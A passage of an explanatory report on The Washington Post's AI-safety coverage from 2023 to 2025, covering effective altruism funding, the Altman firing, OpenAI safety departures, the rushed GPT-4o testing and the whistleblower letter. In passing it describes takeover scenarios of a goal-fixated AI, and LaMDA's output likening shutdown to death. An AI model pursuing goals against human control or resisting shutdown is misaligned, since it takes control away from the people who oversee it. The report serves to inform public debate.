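# How The Washington Post covered AI safety and its politics, 2023 to 2025

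## Rival camps and effective altruism: the coverage up to summer 2023

The Washington Post is a daily newspaper in Washington, D.C., known largely for its reporting on the federal government. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has owned it since 2013. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chatbot, in November 2022, the paper's technology reporters began writing regularly about AI safety, meaning work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They covered it as a dispute over ideas, a problem inside the companies that build AI, and a fight over law. The dispute over ideas came first, and the Post's coverage of it dates back to two articles published before ChatGPT's release.

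In the Post's 2023 articles, "AI safety" often refers narrowly to the movement of people who worry about AI escaping human control. Their greatest fear is existential risk, the risk that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently disempowers it. Researchers in AI ethics, a separate tradition, study harms that AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance and the unpaid use of artists' work. Effective altruism, or EA, is a philosophical and charitable movement whose members try to calculate how to do the most good. AI safety has drawn much of its money and staff from EA. Much of the early money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

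### The technology desk

The Post had expanded its technology coverage well before ChatGPT. Talking Biz News' *Washington Post announces expansion of tech coverage* reported that the paper would add 11 jobs, raising the total from 14 journalists to 25 and enlarging a San Francisco bureau that then had two technology reporters and an editor. TVNewsCheck's *Washington Post Adding Eight News Tech News Positions* dates that expansion to October 2018 and describes another round of hiring, which business editor David Cho attributed to lawmakers' growing interest in regulating the industry.

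The Washington Post had an AI beat by February 2019. *Washington Post hires WSJ reporter Bensinger* (Roush, 2019) describes the job as covering how Google and other powerful companies use algorithms to influence "what we buy, where we live and with whom we work." The two reporters who later wrote most of the articles discussed below had similar beats, focused on corporate power rather than science. Nitasha Tiku joined from Wired in 2019 to cover technology culture. According to *Tiku among the Washington Post layoffs* (Roush, 2026), that meant covering the people who shape Silicon Valley and the people their wealth and power affect; she had earlier covered subjects including the undemocratic side of tech philanthropy. Gerrit De Vynck came from Bloomberg News, and HumanX, a conference organizer, describes his subject as the influence of Big Tech on society, politics, culture and the economy.

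This matters for framing, the term media scholars use for a journalist's choices about what to treat as the problem, whom to treat as an authority, and whose financial interests and motives to examine. The articles below are a small selection from a large output, so they can show how particular reporters made these choices but not how common each choice was.

In *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded 208 articles on AI from the Post, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022. The Post was the most critical of the three, slightly more so than the Times and much more so than the Journal. Half of its articles (24 of 48) focused mainly on AI's drawbacks, against 43 percent at the Times (26 of 60) and 27 percent at the Journal. Post writers also raised power, regulation and ethics more often than Times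 writers, who wrote more about technical shortcomings. Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's survival.

Michael Opgenhaffen of KU Leuven studied the Post and the Times from 1985 to 2020 and found their coverage of AI and automation more optimistic than pessimistic. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis on 300 articles, 100 of them from the Post, lists existential risk among the recurring fears of 2024, along with disinformation, lost jobs, biased algorithms and environmental harm. So a theme that was nearly absent in mid-2022 had become ordinary two years later. None of these samples covers the Post in the first half of 2023, when the theme arrived. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that news sites in general became more cautious and even alarmist.

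### A chatbot and a bankruptcy

Tiku's best-known AI story was about a claim of machine sentience, not extinction. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), published on June 11, 2022, profiled Blake Lemoine, who worked in Google's Responsible AI organization and had concluded that the company's chatbot system, LaMDA, was sentient. Lemoine had started chatting with LaMDA the previous fall to test it for hate speech. In April he sent executives a document with excerpts, including one in which LaMDA's text likened being turned off to death. Two senior people at Google looked into the claim and rejected it. Google then put Lemoine on paid leave for violating its confidentiality policy, and he went public.

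Tiku gave her own answer, writing that such models rely on pattern recognition. She also quoted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, on people's failure to "stop imagining a mind behind" machine-made words. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, admired Lemoine's conscience but saw a computer program in his document. The most telling evidence came from Tiku's own trial. She asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, and it said no. Lemoine said the chatbot had told her what she wanted to hear because she had never treated it like a person. Once she followed his advice on wording, the dialogue became fluent. If LaMDA's answers did follow the questioner's expectations, Lemoine's own transcripts proved very little, though Tiku left readers to infer this.

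AI researchers almost unanimously rejected his claim, Kahn (2022) reported two days later in the Fortune article *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient' is ridiculous*. In Tiku's account, the danger was that people would mistake a program for a person. She cited AI ethicists as her authorities and scrutinized Google. That year the Post also ran an essay by Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, the other former co-lead of the Ethical AI team. In a passage that Vicsek and colleagues quote, Mitchell and Gebru urged journalists to hold power to account and stop falling for seemingly magical AI.

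Five months later, Tiku (2022) wrote about the donors in *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny*. The article appeared on November 17, six days after Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy and thirteen days before ChatGPT came out. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of EA's founders, had met Bankman-Fried, then a student, and encouraged him to earn a lot in finance and give it away. His trading firm's first hires came from EA, and an EA connection provided its first $50 million. Bankman-Fried later announced a charitable fund with MacAskill as an adviser.

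Tiku gave good evidence that people in EA polished Sam Bankman-Fried's reputation, but weaker evidence that EA shielded him, as the headline claimed. She cited admiring profiles that mentioned his Toyota Corolla, and a podcast from the EA career service 80,000 Hours whose host laughed off the idea that Bankman-Fried's pledge to donate was insincere. She named no investor or regulator who held back because of his reputation.

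The article's history of how EA came to care about AI was the part that mattered later. Tiku wrote that the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom shared a worry that AI as smart as humans could spin out of control, and that the idea might have stayed in online forums and white papers if a few tycoons had not taken it up. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 for safety research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that studies existential risks. Open Philanthropy had given $255.8 million to work on AI risk and $234 million to grow the EA community. It had also given $728.8 million to global health and development, more than the other two combined, which fits poorly with a story about a movement drifting from the world's poor toward AI.

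Tiku's definition of existential risk was also loaded. She wrote that for Bostrom it meant anything standing in the way of a far-future utopia of "digital people." Bostrom's own definition, in a 2013 paper, covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent loss of its potential. People can fear extinction without caring about simulated people. A criticism in the article from inside the field has held up better. Carla Zoe Cremer, a doctoral student at Oxford, said people in EA had come to prize being "value-aligned" above technical expertise.

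### Four factions and two open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Musk signed it. In April The Post explained the quarrel behind the letter in a guide for outsiders, which ITPro Today reprinted as *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023). The guide sorts Silicon Valley's AI world into four camps and describes what each camp's members argue, who is behind it and how much influence it has.

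| Camp | What its members argue | People and money the Post named |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | AI must follow its programmers' intentions and must not seek power | Open Philanthropy; Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund |
| AGI believers | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as capable as a human, is coming and will bring great benefits | OpenAI and DeepMind; investors Musk and Peter Thiel |
| AI doomers | A sufficiently powerful AI will wipe out human life | Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, with $1.6 million from Thiel and about $14.8 million from Open Philanthropy |
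| AI ethicists | Present harms come first, and talk of apocalypse overstates what AI can do and helps companies sell it | Researchers Gebru, Abeba Birhane and Deborah Raji |

In the last row, on who is behind the ethicists, the Post named scholars, praised their research as crucial and listed no donors. For the safety and doomer camps, it listed billionaires and grants. Each entry may be accurate, but a reader comes away thinking that only one side of the argument has funders.

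The guide is fairer to AI safety elsewhere. It credits AI safety proponents inside the big labs with useful ways of making AI safer for users. It also reports a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave a median estimate of 10 percent that human inability to control AI could end humanity, and notes that the group behind the survey, AI Impacts, had support from four EA-affiliated organizations. Readers should know about that support, which is a reason to check how the group ran its survey but doesn't explain why the researchers answered as they did.

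In May, De Vynck's *The debate over whether AI will destroy us is dividing Silicon Valley* reduced the four camps to two. The main person raising the alarm was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google. Hinton now expected AI smarter than humans in five to 20 years, rather than the 30 to 100 he had once predicted. He told De Vynck that he had changed his mind after asking the latest models complex questions that he thought required understanding and not just prediction of the next word. On the other side were Gebru and Sara Hooker, who ran the research lab of the start-up Cohere. Hooker argued that most risk in technology builds up gradually from limitations already present, so a sudden escape by a machine was the wrong thing to plan for. She also said that far more active researchers focused on current risk than on existential risk.

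De Vynck supported Hooker's point with anonymous interviews inside Big Tech companies, where many engineers did not think an AI takeover was a worry for now, but he gave no count. The article conflates what people work on with what they believe. A researcher can spend every working day on biased training data and still put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, so the claim does not conflict with the survey in the April guide.

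Gebru based her case on a paper she wrote in 2020 with Mitchell, Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. They described language models as "stochastic parrots," systems that predict likely words with no concept of their meaning, and warned that fluent text would lead people to see the models as sentient. Gebru says that Google suppressed the paper and fired her for speaking out. The four replied to the pause letter that the real problem was companies' exploitative practices, and that a fantasized apocalypse was a dangerous distraction from them. De Vynck also examined the other side's motives. Musk had signed the letter while setting up his own AI company, and Microsoft, whose researchers saw "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, stood to gain if the public agreed.

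By then the letter had 27,000 signatures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not signed it and said it lacked "technical nuance."

He did sign a shorter statement on May 30, a single sentence from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The Post counted more than 350 signatories, including 38 people from Google DeepMind, and noted that the chief executives of Google and Microsoft were not among them, in a report that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023). The center's press page lists the story as *AI poses 'Risk of Extinction', say experts* and credits it to Pranshu Verma.

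Skeptics told the Post that companies profit when people think their products are more powerful than they are, and that talk of distant dangers could help them preempt rules on nearer ones. Tim Wu, a former White House adviser, said that nobody had yet shown AI to be like nuclear technology. He gave that interview the week before the statement, so he was responding to the comparison in general. Dan Hendrycks, who led the center, argued that the world was underestimating the danger, but the Post did not give his reasons.

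A more basic fault in that spring's coverage was that it tied existential risk to sentience. The May 30 report described the feared scenario as one in which the technology "grows sentient" and attacks humans. De Vynck, looking back at Lemoine, wrote that his views no longer seemed so out of place, but Lemoine's claim had been about LaMDA's inner life, not whether it was dangerous. The argument for existential risk does not require sentience, because a system could pursue a badly chosen goal very competently without feeling anything. In July, Tiku correctly explained that in such scenarios the AI fixates on a goal, even one as dull as making paper clips, and causes extinction in pursuit of it.

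### Stanford

That explanation comes from "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse," which the Post published on July 5, 2023, and the Anchorage Daily News reprinted in full. Tiku focused on two people. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, helped develop a freshman class on human extinction in 2018. He expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some cared more about AI destroying mankind. Gabriel Mukobi, 23, had just graduated and had announced a student group, Stanford AI Alignment, the summer before.

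Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into what Tiku called a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI, including think tanks, prizes, research funding and scholarships. Its grants of more than $1.5 million had launched the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which Edwards ran with the epidemiologist Steve Luby. A new fellowship paid student leaders up to $80,000 a year, with $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for group expenses. Within a year and a half, AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe.

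The most awkward material came from Mukobi's own blog post announcing the group, which included a drawing of a tree. The soil was a broad body of students, the roots were the promising ones, and the trunk was the pipeline that would carry them upward. To protect the group's reputation, he wrote, "we'll prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors." The post openly described what Cremer had complained about. Mukobi's recruiting email that September promised free boba tea and did not mention EA. Edwards made a related point, that the movement's online forums cut out "the academic world" by circulating readable essays and relying on commenters instead of peer review.

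The article amply supports its subtitle, which described a billionaire-backed movement recruiting students. It shows well-funded clubs at elite schools, but it doesn't show that the schools themselves "became fixated," as the headline claimed. About 100 of Stanford's more than 17,000 students had completed the group's discussion courses, and Mukobi thought that Stanford lagged behind Berkeley. His plan bypassed the faculty, and the computer science department was only then about to offer a class on alignment. The article names other universities only in a list.

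The ending is also at odds with the headline. By then Edwards, the article's chief skeptic, objected less to AI safety as a subject than to how the movement had been teaching it. He dismissed the idea that AI could take over the computers needed to end humanity ("Not happening") and still ranked climate change as the bigger threat, but ChatGPT and the quick releases after it had persuaded him that there should be room to think about AI safety. He was pleased that the new class would be a regular Stanford class, not taught by students or outside experts. Luby had moved further, and said that nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have real concerns.

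In the article, Gebru said that the movement had "hijacked" the conversation about AI. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that harms such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response and have the same root as the larger risks, namely AI systems that do not behave as their programmers intended. He said the foundation had chosen to work on the speculative risks, as it once had on pandemics, because others were neglecting them. Some harms do have this root, but that does little to answer Gebru's main complaint, because when a company takes artists' work without payment, its system is doing what its makers wanted.

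On the day the article came out, Lizka (2023), in *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, opened a thread about it on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Only a handful of people commented. The most informative was Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy, who thanked Tiku for letting the foundation respond to a number of points before publication. He accepted the half-billion figure as a fair account of eight years' spending on AI, provided one counted EA and existential risk work as partly about AI. But under 5 percent had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. That is less than $25 million, and a reader who met the larger figure one sentence after "an army of elite college students" would have guessed far more. (Tiku's two figures from November 2022, for AI risk and for EA community growth, add up to $489.8 million, which may be where the total came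 from.)

Gertler said that the $80,000 was a prorated ceiling for someone organizing full-time in an expensive city, and that most grants were much lower. One organizer's typical budget, for food, books, software and an annual retreat, came to about $7,500, far below $100,000. Tiku's numbers were accurate, since she wrote "as much as" and "up to," but she gave the maximum each time and never the typical amount.

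Others in Lizka's thread disagreed about the article's tone. Nathan Young found it "within tolerance" and even "pretty supportive." Jeff Kaufman put it at about 40 percent of the way from unsupportive to supportive and listed wording that bothered him, such as "enthralled" and "dorm-room musings." He also objected that Tiku had attached a conflict of interest to a 2016 blog post by Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's co-chief executive. Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law co-founded the AI company Anthropic only later. Kaufman is right about the dates, although the family tie was real by 2023 and worth printing. His claim that autonomous weapons were as hypothetical as rogue AI was weaker, since De Vynck had counted their deployment among the problems AI was already causing. Another commenter posted a ChatGPT analysis of the article's sentiment, which included quotations that do not appear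 in the article.

Some of the unease about paid student organizing came from within effective altruism. A former president of Columbia University's EA group argued in *University EA groups need fixing* that paying organizers may do harm, that retreats can be manipulative and that campus groups have poor standards of reasoning. The author, who had left the movement, drew mostly on one university and was not replying to Tiku.

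## Inside OpenAI: the dismissal of Altman, departures and whistleblowers, 2023 to 2024

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying little more than that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit lab that meant to build superhuman AI safely. When it added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the nonprofit's directors stayed in charge, with unusual powers that included the right to dismiss the chief executive. After the firing, nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to quit. By the following Wednesday, Altman had his job back and most of the directors were leaving.

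Because the board said so little, reporters had to piece together its reasons from anonymous sources. The Post published three main accounts in three weeks, and the first does not fit well with the other two.

### Why the board fired Altman

De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023), in *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry*, described a power struggle between Altman, who was pushing to commercialize the technology, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who worried about the company's commitment to safety. They presented it as part of a larger rift between companies racing to dominate the market and a "near-religious movement" to keep AI under human control. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) gave much the same reading on the same day and credited Bloomberg for part of it.

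The article also offered material for the explanation that blamed effective altruism. Two of the directors who voted Altman out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, worked for think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded. Toner held the former seat of Holden Karnofsky, who joined the board when Open Philanthropy put $30 million into OpenAI. Some people around Altman already distrusted the movement. At a private dinner shortly before the firing, the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman about the movement's influence, according to The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, which summarizes a later Wall Street Journal report.

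These work ties do not show why the two directors voted as they did, and two votes could not carry a board of six. The other two votes came from Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. De Vynck and colleagues reported no link between either man and effective altruism, but wrote that every remaining director except Sutskever was closer to the movement against existential risk than to building a business. The only evidence they gave for D'Angelo was his remark to Forbes that he hoped OpenAI could do more good than it would by becoming another giant corporation.

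Later in the same article, the Post quoted a memo it had obtained that was evidence against the article's opening. In it, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the board had not acted over "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and called the affair a breakdown in communication between Altman and the directors. Lightcap was relaying what executives had gathered from the board, and he needed to calm an anxious staff. But the memo was the only document anyone had at that point, and it contradicted the anonymous sources on safety.

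Four days later the Post largely dropped the ideological explanation. *Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him* (Dwoskin and Tiku, 2023) cites a person familiar with the board's proceedings, who said that the directors believed Altman was trying to avoid any checks on his power and that no single event had prompted them to act. The article, which Gulf News reprinted, attributes the ideological explanation to "numerous news media reports." It doesn't mention that the Post had published one of them, or that Tiku had helped write it.

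Its main news was about Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that Altman ran from 2014 to 2019. Three people told Dwoskin and Tiku that Paul Graham, Y Combinator's founder and Altman's mentor, had flown from Britain to San Francisco to remove Altman for putting his own interests first. Sources also said that Altman's absences annoyed colleagues and start-ups, and one said that OpenAI was the biggest of his outside priorities. Graham did not respond to the Post. Other outlets described the removal in stronger terms. In *This Apparently Wasn't the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired*, Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that Graham had done "the sacking."

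Graham denied this on X in May 2024. He wrote that when Altman was about to become chief executive of OpenAI's new for-profit arm, Y Combinator's leaders told him to choose between the two jobs, and that they would have been happy for him to stay. In both versions, Altman left because OpenAI was taking up his time. They differ on whether he had a choice and whether anyone accused him of selfishness. Without that accusation, the episode is hardly a precedent for his dismissal by OpenAI's board. Graham was there and spoke under his own name, but he was a longtime patron of Altman's. The Post had three sources, though all were anonymous.

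A story can also seem better supported than it is because several people repeat it. In a 2023 memo, Sutskever told OpenAI's independent directors that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He later testified that he had heard this from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and had not checked it.

That same week, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported a more dramatic explanation. It cited two people who said that staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity, and that the letter was a key development before Altman's firing.

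Tiku's third article, on December 8, returned to Altman's conduct. According to the extracts in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Leaders Warned of Abusive Behavior before Sam Altman’s Firing* (2023), a few senior leaders had alleged to the board that fall that Altman was psychologically abusive, pitted employees against each other and caused chaos and delays. Several employees said they feared retaliation. The complaints led the directors to review his conduct and, according to Tiku's sources, were a major factor in the firing. Several directors also thought he had lied to them while trying to get Toner off the board after she published a paper criticizing OpenAI.

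All of this came from two people familiar with the board's thinking. The word "abusive" reached readers third-hand, from employees to directors to Tiku's informants, and Tiku noted that the directors had not used it. Her informants were also close to the losing side, which by then had good reason to want its case heard. Bloomberg published an overlapping report the same day, and Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior* quotes both. The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023) also describes months of worry about Altman's maneuvering and lack of openness with directors.

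An obvious objection was that more than 95 percent of the staff had signed a letter demanding Altman's return. Tiku responded by citing posts from people identified as current employees, who described intense peer pressure to sign. Some of the posts were on Blind, an anonymous app that requires a work email address. They are a reason to doubt that everyone who signed was vouching for Altman's character, but a handful of posts can't show how many people signed reluctantly. Employees also had a financial reason to sign, because their equity was worth far more with the company intact.

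Tiku's account has held up well. In May 2024 Toner spoke on the record about the firing. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that she complained the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Two years later, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever confirmed on the stand that he had written the memo accusing Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying."

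This confirms what the directors believed when they voted. It is weaker evidence of what Altman did, because Toner and Sutskever were the people whose beliefs the Post had described, and Sutskever had relied heavily on what Murati told him. The trial did not settle the matter either. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury rejected Musk's claims without ruling on the merits of his complaint.

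The two sides agree that concern about product safety did not drive the dismissal. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, said in a statement quoted by Windows Central that an investigation had found no concern about product safety, security or the pace of development behind the decision. Toner's account is about honesty and oversight. Safety probably mattered in the background, because directors who fear catastrophe may mind being misled more than other directors would. But a board that believes its chief executive is lying to it has reason to fire him, whatever its members think of effective altruism.

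### The departures of May 2024

Sutskever never went back to work after Altman's return. OpenAI announced his resignation in May 2024, the day after it launched its GPT-4o model, and Jan Leike resigned the same week. The two had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI created in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial, while Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with its leaders about priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

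Other outlets broke the most important stories about this. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen sources who said the team never got close to that amount and that executives routinely turned down its requests for more. One said nobody had ever defined the promise, so it could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth year. The sources disagreed about whether the team's trouble getting computing power began after Altman's failed firing or had existed from the start.

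Vox revealed that departing employees had to sign agreements never to criticize OpenAI or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never enforced it and was changing the paperwork. In June, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the freedom to voice their concerns. The New York Times covered the letter. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found few specifics in the whistleblowers' claims. The one concrete allegation in the Times article was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

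The Post covered the resignations at most length in a July article on GPT-4o, citing them as evidence that OpenAI's culture was changing. The exits continued, and in late August Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

### One week to test GPT-4o

The Post's July 12, 2024, article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, gave details that the open letter lacked. Three people, anonymous because they feared retaliation, said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush through a new testing protocol so that GPT-4o could launch in May, on a date OpenAI's leaders had set. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and testers then did the evaluations in a single week.

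The reporters compared this with the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other companies had made to the White House in the summer of 2023, which included rigorous tests of new models for dangers such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI then set up a "preparedness" team to study catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. GPT-4o was the first big test of the team's procedures.

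Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process." She said it had tested the model extensively, internally and externally, and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. A member of the preparedness team, whom OpenAI put forward as a representative but who also insisted on anonymity, confirmed that the evaluations took one week and conceded that the timing was "squeezed." He said that was enough time to complete them but "just not the best way to do it," and that the team had told itself not to do it again.

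He also gave the best defense of the company in the article. In April he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs for weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the internal group that reviews the results that it would have little time. If all this is right, the party was less reckless than it sounds, because the company had a version to launch whatever the tests found.

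The story rests on three unnamed people, but the company confirmed its central fact. Whether a week of testing was enough remains in dispute, and the article offers no way to tell. None of the sources said that the tests had missed a danger, and the employees had expected the model to pass. The only named insider in the article who complained about rushed testing, the engineer William Saunders, had resigned in February, so he could describe a pattern of rushed testing but not how GPT-4o was tested.

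It is also unclear whether OpenAI broke its promise. The article cites no minimum length for the tests, and White House spokeswoman Robyn Patterson said only that the administration expected companies to meet their commitments. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a former DeepMind researcher, more usefully concluded that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their own policies. The public learned how long the tests took from employees who spoke to reporters.

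The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* suggested that either OpenAI was reckless or its managers privately thought the dangers of current AI were exaggerated. A more ordinary explanation fits the facts at least as well. Managers who expect a model to pass will treat the test as a formality. They may be right about that model, but the habit becomes dangerous when they are wrong about a later one.

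In 2023, Tiku's articles on Stanford and on effective altruism's campus funding examined the money behind people who feared catastrophic AI. Here the reporters scrutinized the company instead, and people who worked on catastrophic risk were their sources. One passage keeps the older framing, attributing the idea of catastrophic risk to "an influential faction" and adding that many researchers find it speculative.

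### The letter to the SEC

A day later the Post published *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), which eDiscovery Today credits to Pranshu Verma, Cat Zakrzewski and Tiku. Whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and followed it with a seven-page letter to its chairman, Gary Gensler. The reporters got the letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican.

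The legal theory turns on the wording of contracts. An SEC rule from 2011 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by means of a confidentiality agreement. The agency also pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties in successful cases. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements made employees

- waive their right to that payment,
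- get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities, and
- refrain from disparaging the company, with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.

Under this theory, a contract that discourages people from going to the SEC can break the rule by itself, even if nobody has suffered retaliation. The whistleblowers asked the agency to obtain all of OpenAI's agreements, make the company tell past and present employees about their rights, and fine it for each improper contract.

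However, the rule protects reports of securities violations, and a dangerous AI model is not in itself one. The headline, about staff "sharing dangers," therefore overstates what the legal theory covers. To address this limit, the whistleblowers argued in the letter that the agreements might also violate President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which relied on insiders being free to report risks.

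Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. Her response did not specifically address two of the three allegations, those on consent and payment. The change she described was for departing employees, and eDiscovery Today asked what applied to those still working there.

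Like the Post, the Associated Press obtained the letter from Grassley's office, and it credited the Post with reporting it first. The AP story, which ABC News ran as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, dates the letter to July 1 and says it represents "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers, so there may have been only one complainant. The story confirms that the letter was real and what was in it, but adds no evidence on whether the allegations are true.

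The complaint is one side's case, made by a lawyer, Stephen Kohn, for clients who could profit from a penalty. The reporters quoted the letter's description of the contracts, not the contracts themselves. Still, this complaint had better support than most. Vox had already exposed the harsh exit terms and Altman had admitted that they existed, which makes it easier to believe that OpenAI's lawyers had been careless or aggressive elsewhere. Anyone with the power to demand the documents could also easily check the clauses on consent and payment.

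Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation, and the agency did not comment. Grassley said the agreements appeared to have a chilling effect and had to change. Later in July, a group of senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to Altman to ask about safety and the treatment of employees who raise concerns. California legislators put whistleblower protections into SB 1047, the AI safety bill then before them, and into its narrower successor, SB 53. In May 2025, Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect people who report dangers from AI, even when no securities law is involved.

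## Lobbying and California's AI safety bill, autumn 2023 to autumn 2024

Governments began to act on AI safety a few weeks before OpenAI's board fired Altman. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. That week Britain hosted a summit on AI safety, where governments signed a statement saying they should have a role in testing new models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the world should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework." The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic backed the statement.

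The next week the Post published "Big Tech wants AI regulation. The rest of Silicon Valley is skeptical," which Stars and Stripes reprinted. The article was about a suspicion that the biggest AI companies welcomed safety rules because the rules would keep rivals out.

### The case against Big Tech's motives

Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, warned governments against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy." Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had taken huge investments from Big Tech, did not speak for most people in the industry. He called the rest a "silent majority" who would rather build things than lobby. His firm had sent Biden a letter of concern signed by the heads of Replit, Mistral and Shopify.

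Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI lab, worried that Big Tech's lobbyists might get rules written at the expense of start-ups that use open-source models. Developers release these models for free, so start-ups can build on them instead of paying Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. "I just have a hard time seeing how humanity could go extinct," Ng told the Post. He said that fears of extinction gave governments cover to regulate, and that he regretted not pushing back harder.

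Google and Anthropic did not comment. Microsoft pointed to congressional testimony in which its president, Brad Smith, supported licensing by an independent government body. OpenAI pointed to a tweet in which Altman favored regulating established companies with powerful models but warned against damaging competition. The Post took the rest of the large firms' case from earlier statements that good rules could prevent disasters, encourage investment and reassure the public. It added that taking part in the discussion gives executives influence over the rules.

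The Post established that the protest letter existed and who had signed it, but reported the central claim, that safety rules would shut out small competitors, without verifying it. Nobody in the article named a requirement that a start-up could not meet or estimated the cost, and Casado offered no evidence for his claim of a silent majority. The order's main reporting rule covered only models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, several times what outsiders estimated for GPT-4, so it would not have applied to nearly every company Tan had in mind. The order also did not require anyone to get approval before releasing a model, although the Post wrote of "testing and approval guidelines."

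The suspicion was still reasonable, because governments can lower a threshold, and a reporting rule can grow into the licensing that Microsoft openly favored, which would be a real barrier to newcomers. But the Post looked for self-interest on only one side, as it had in its April guide to the four camps. It introduced Andreessen Horowitz as an early investor in Facebook, Slack and Lyft without mentioning that the firm had a stake in Replit, whose chief executive had signed the letter. It also left out that Ng ran a fund that starts AI companies.

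The article also didn't account for Meta, which was as big as the other giants but released its models for free and had its own reasons to dislike new rules. This omission became obvious the next year, when California's legislature took up a bill with real penalties.

### What SB 1047 required

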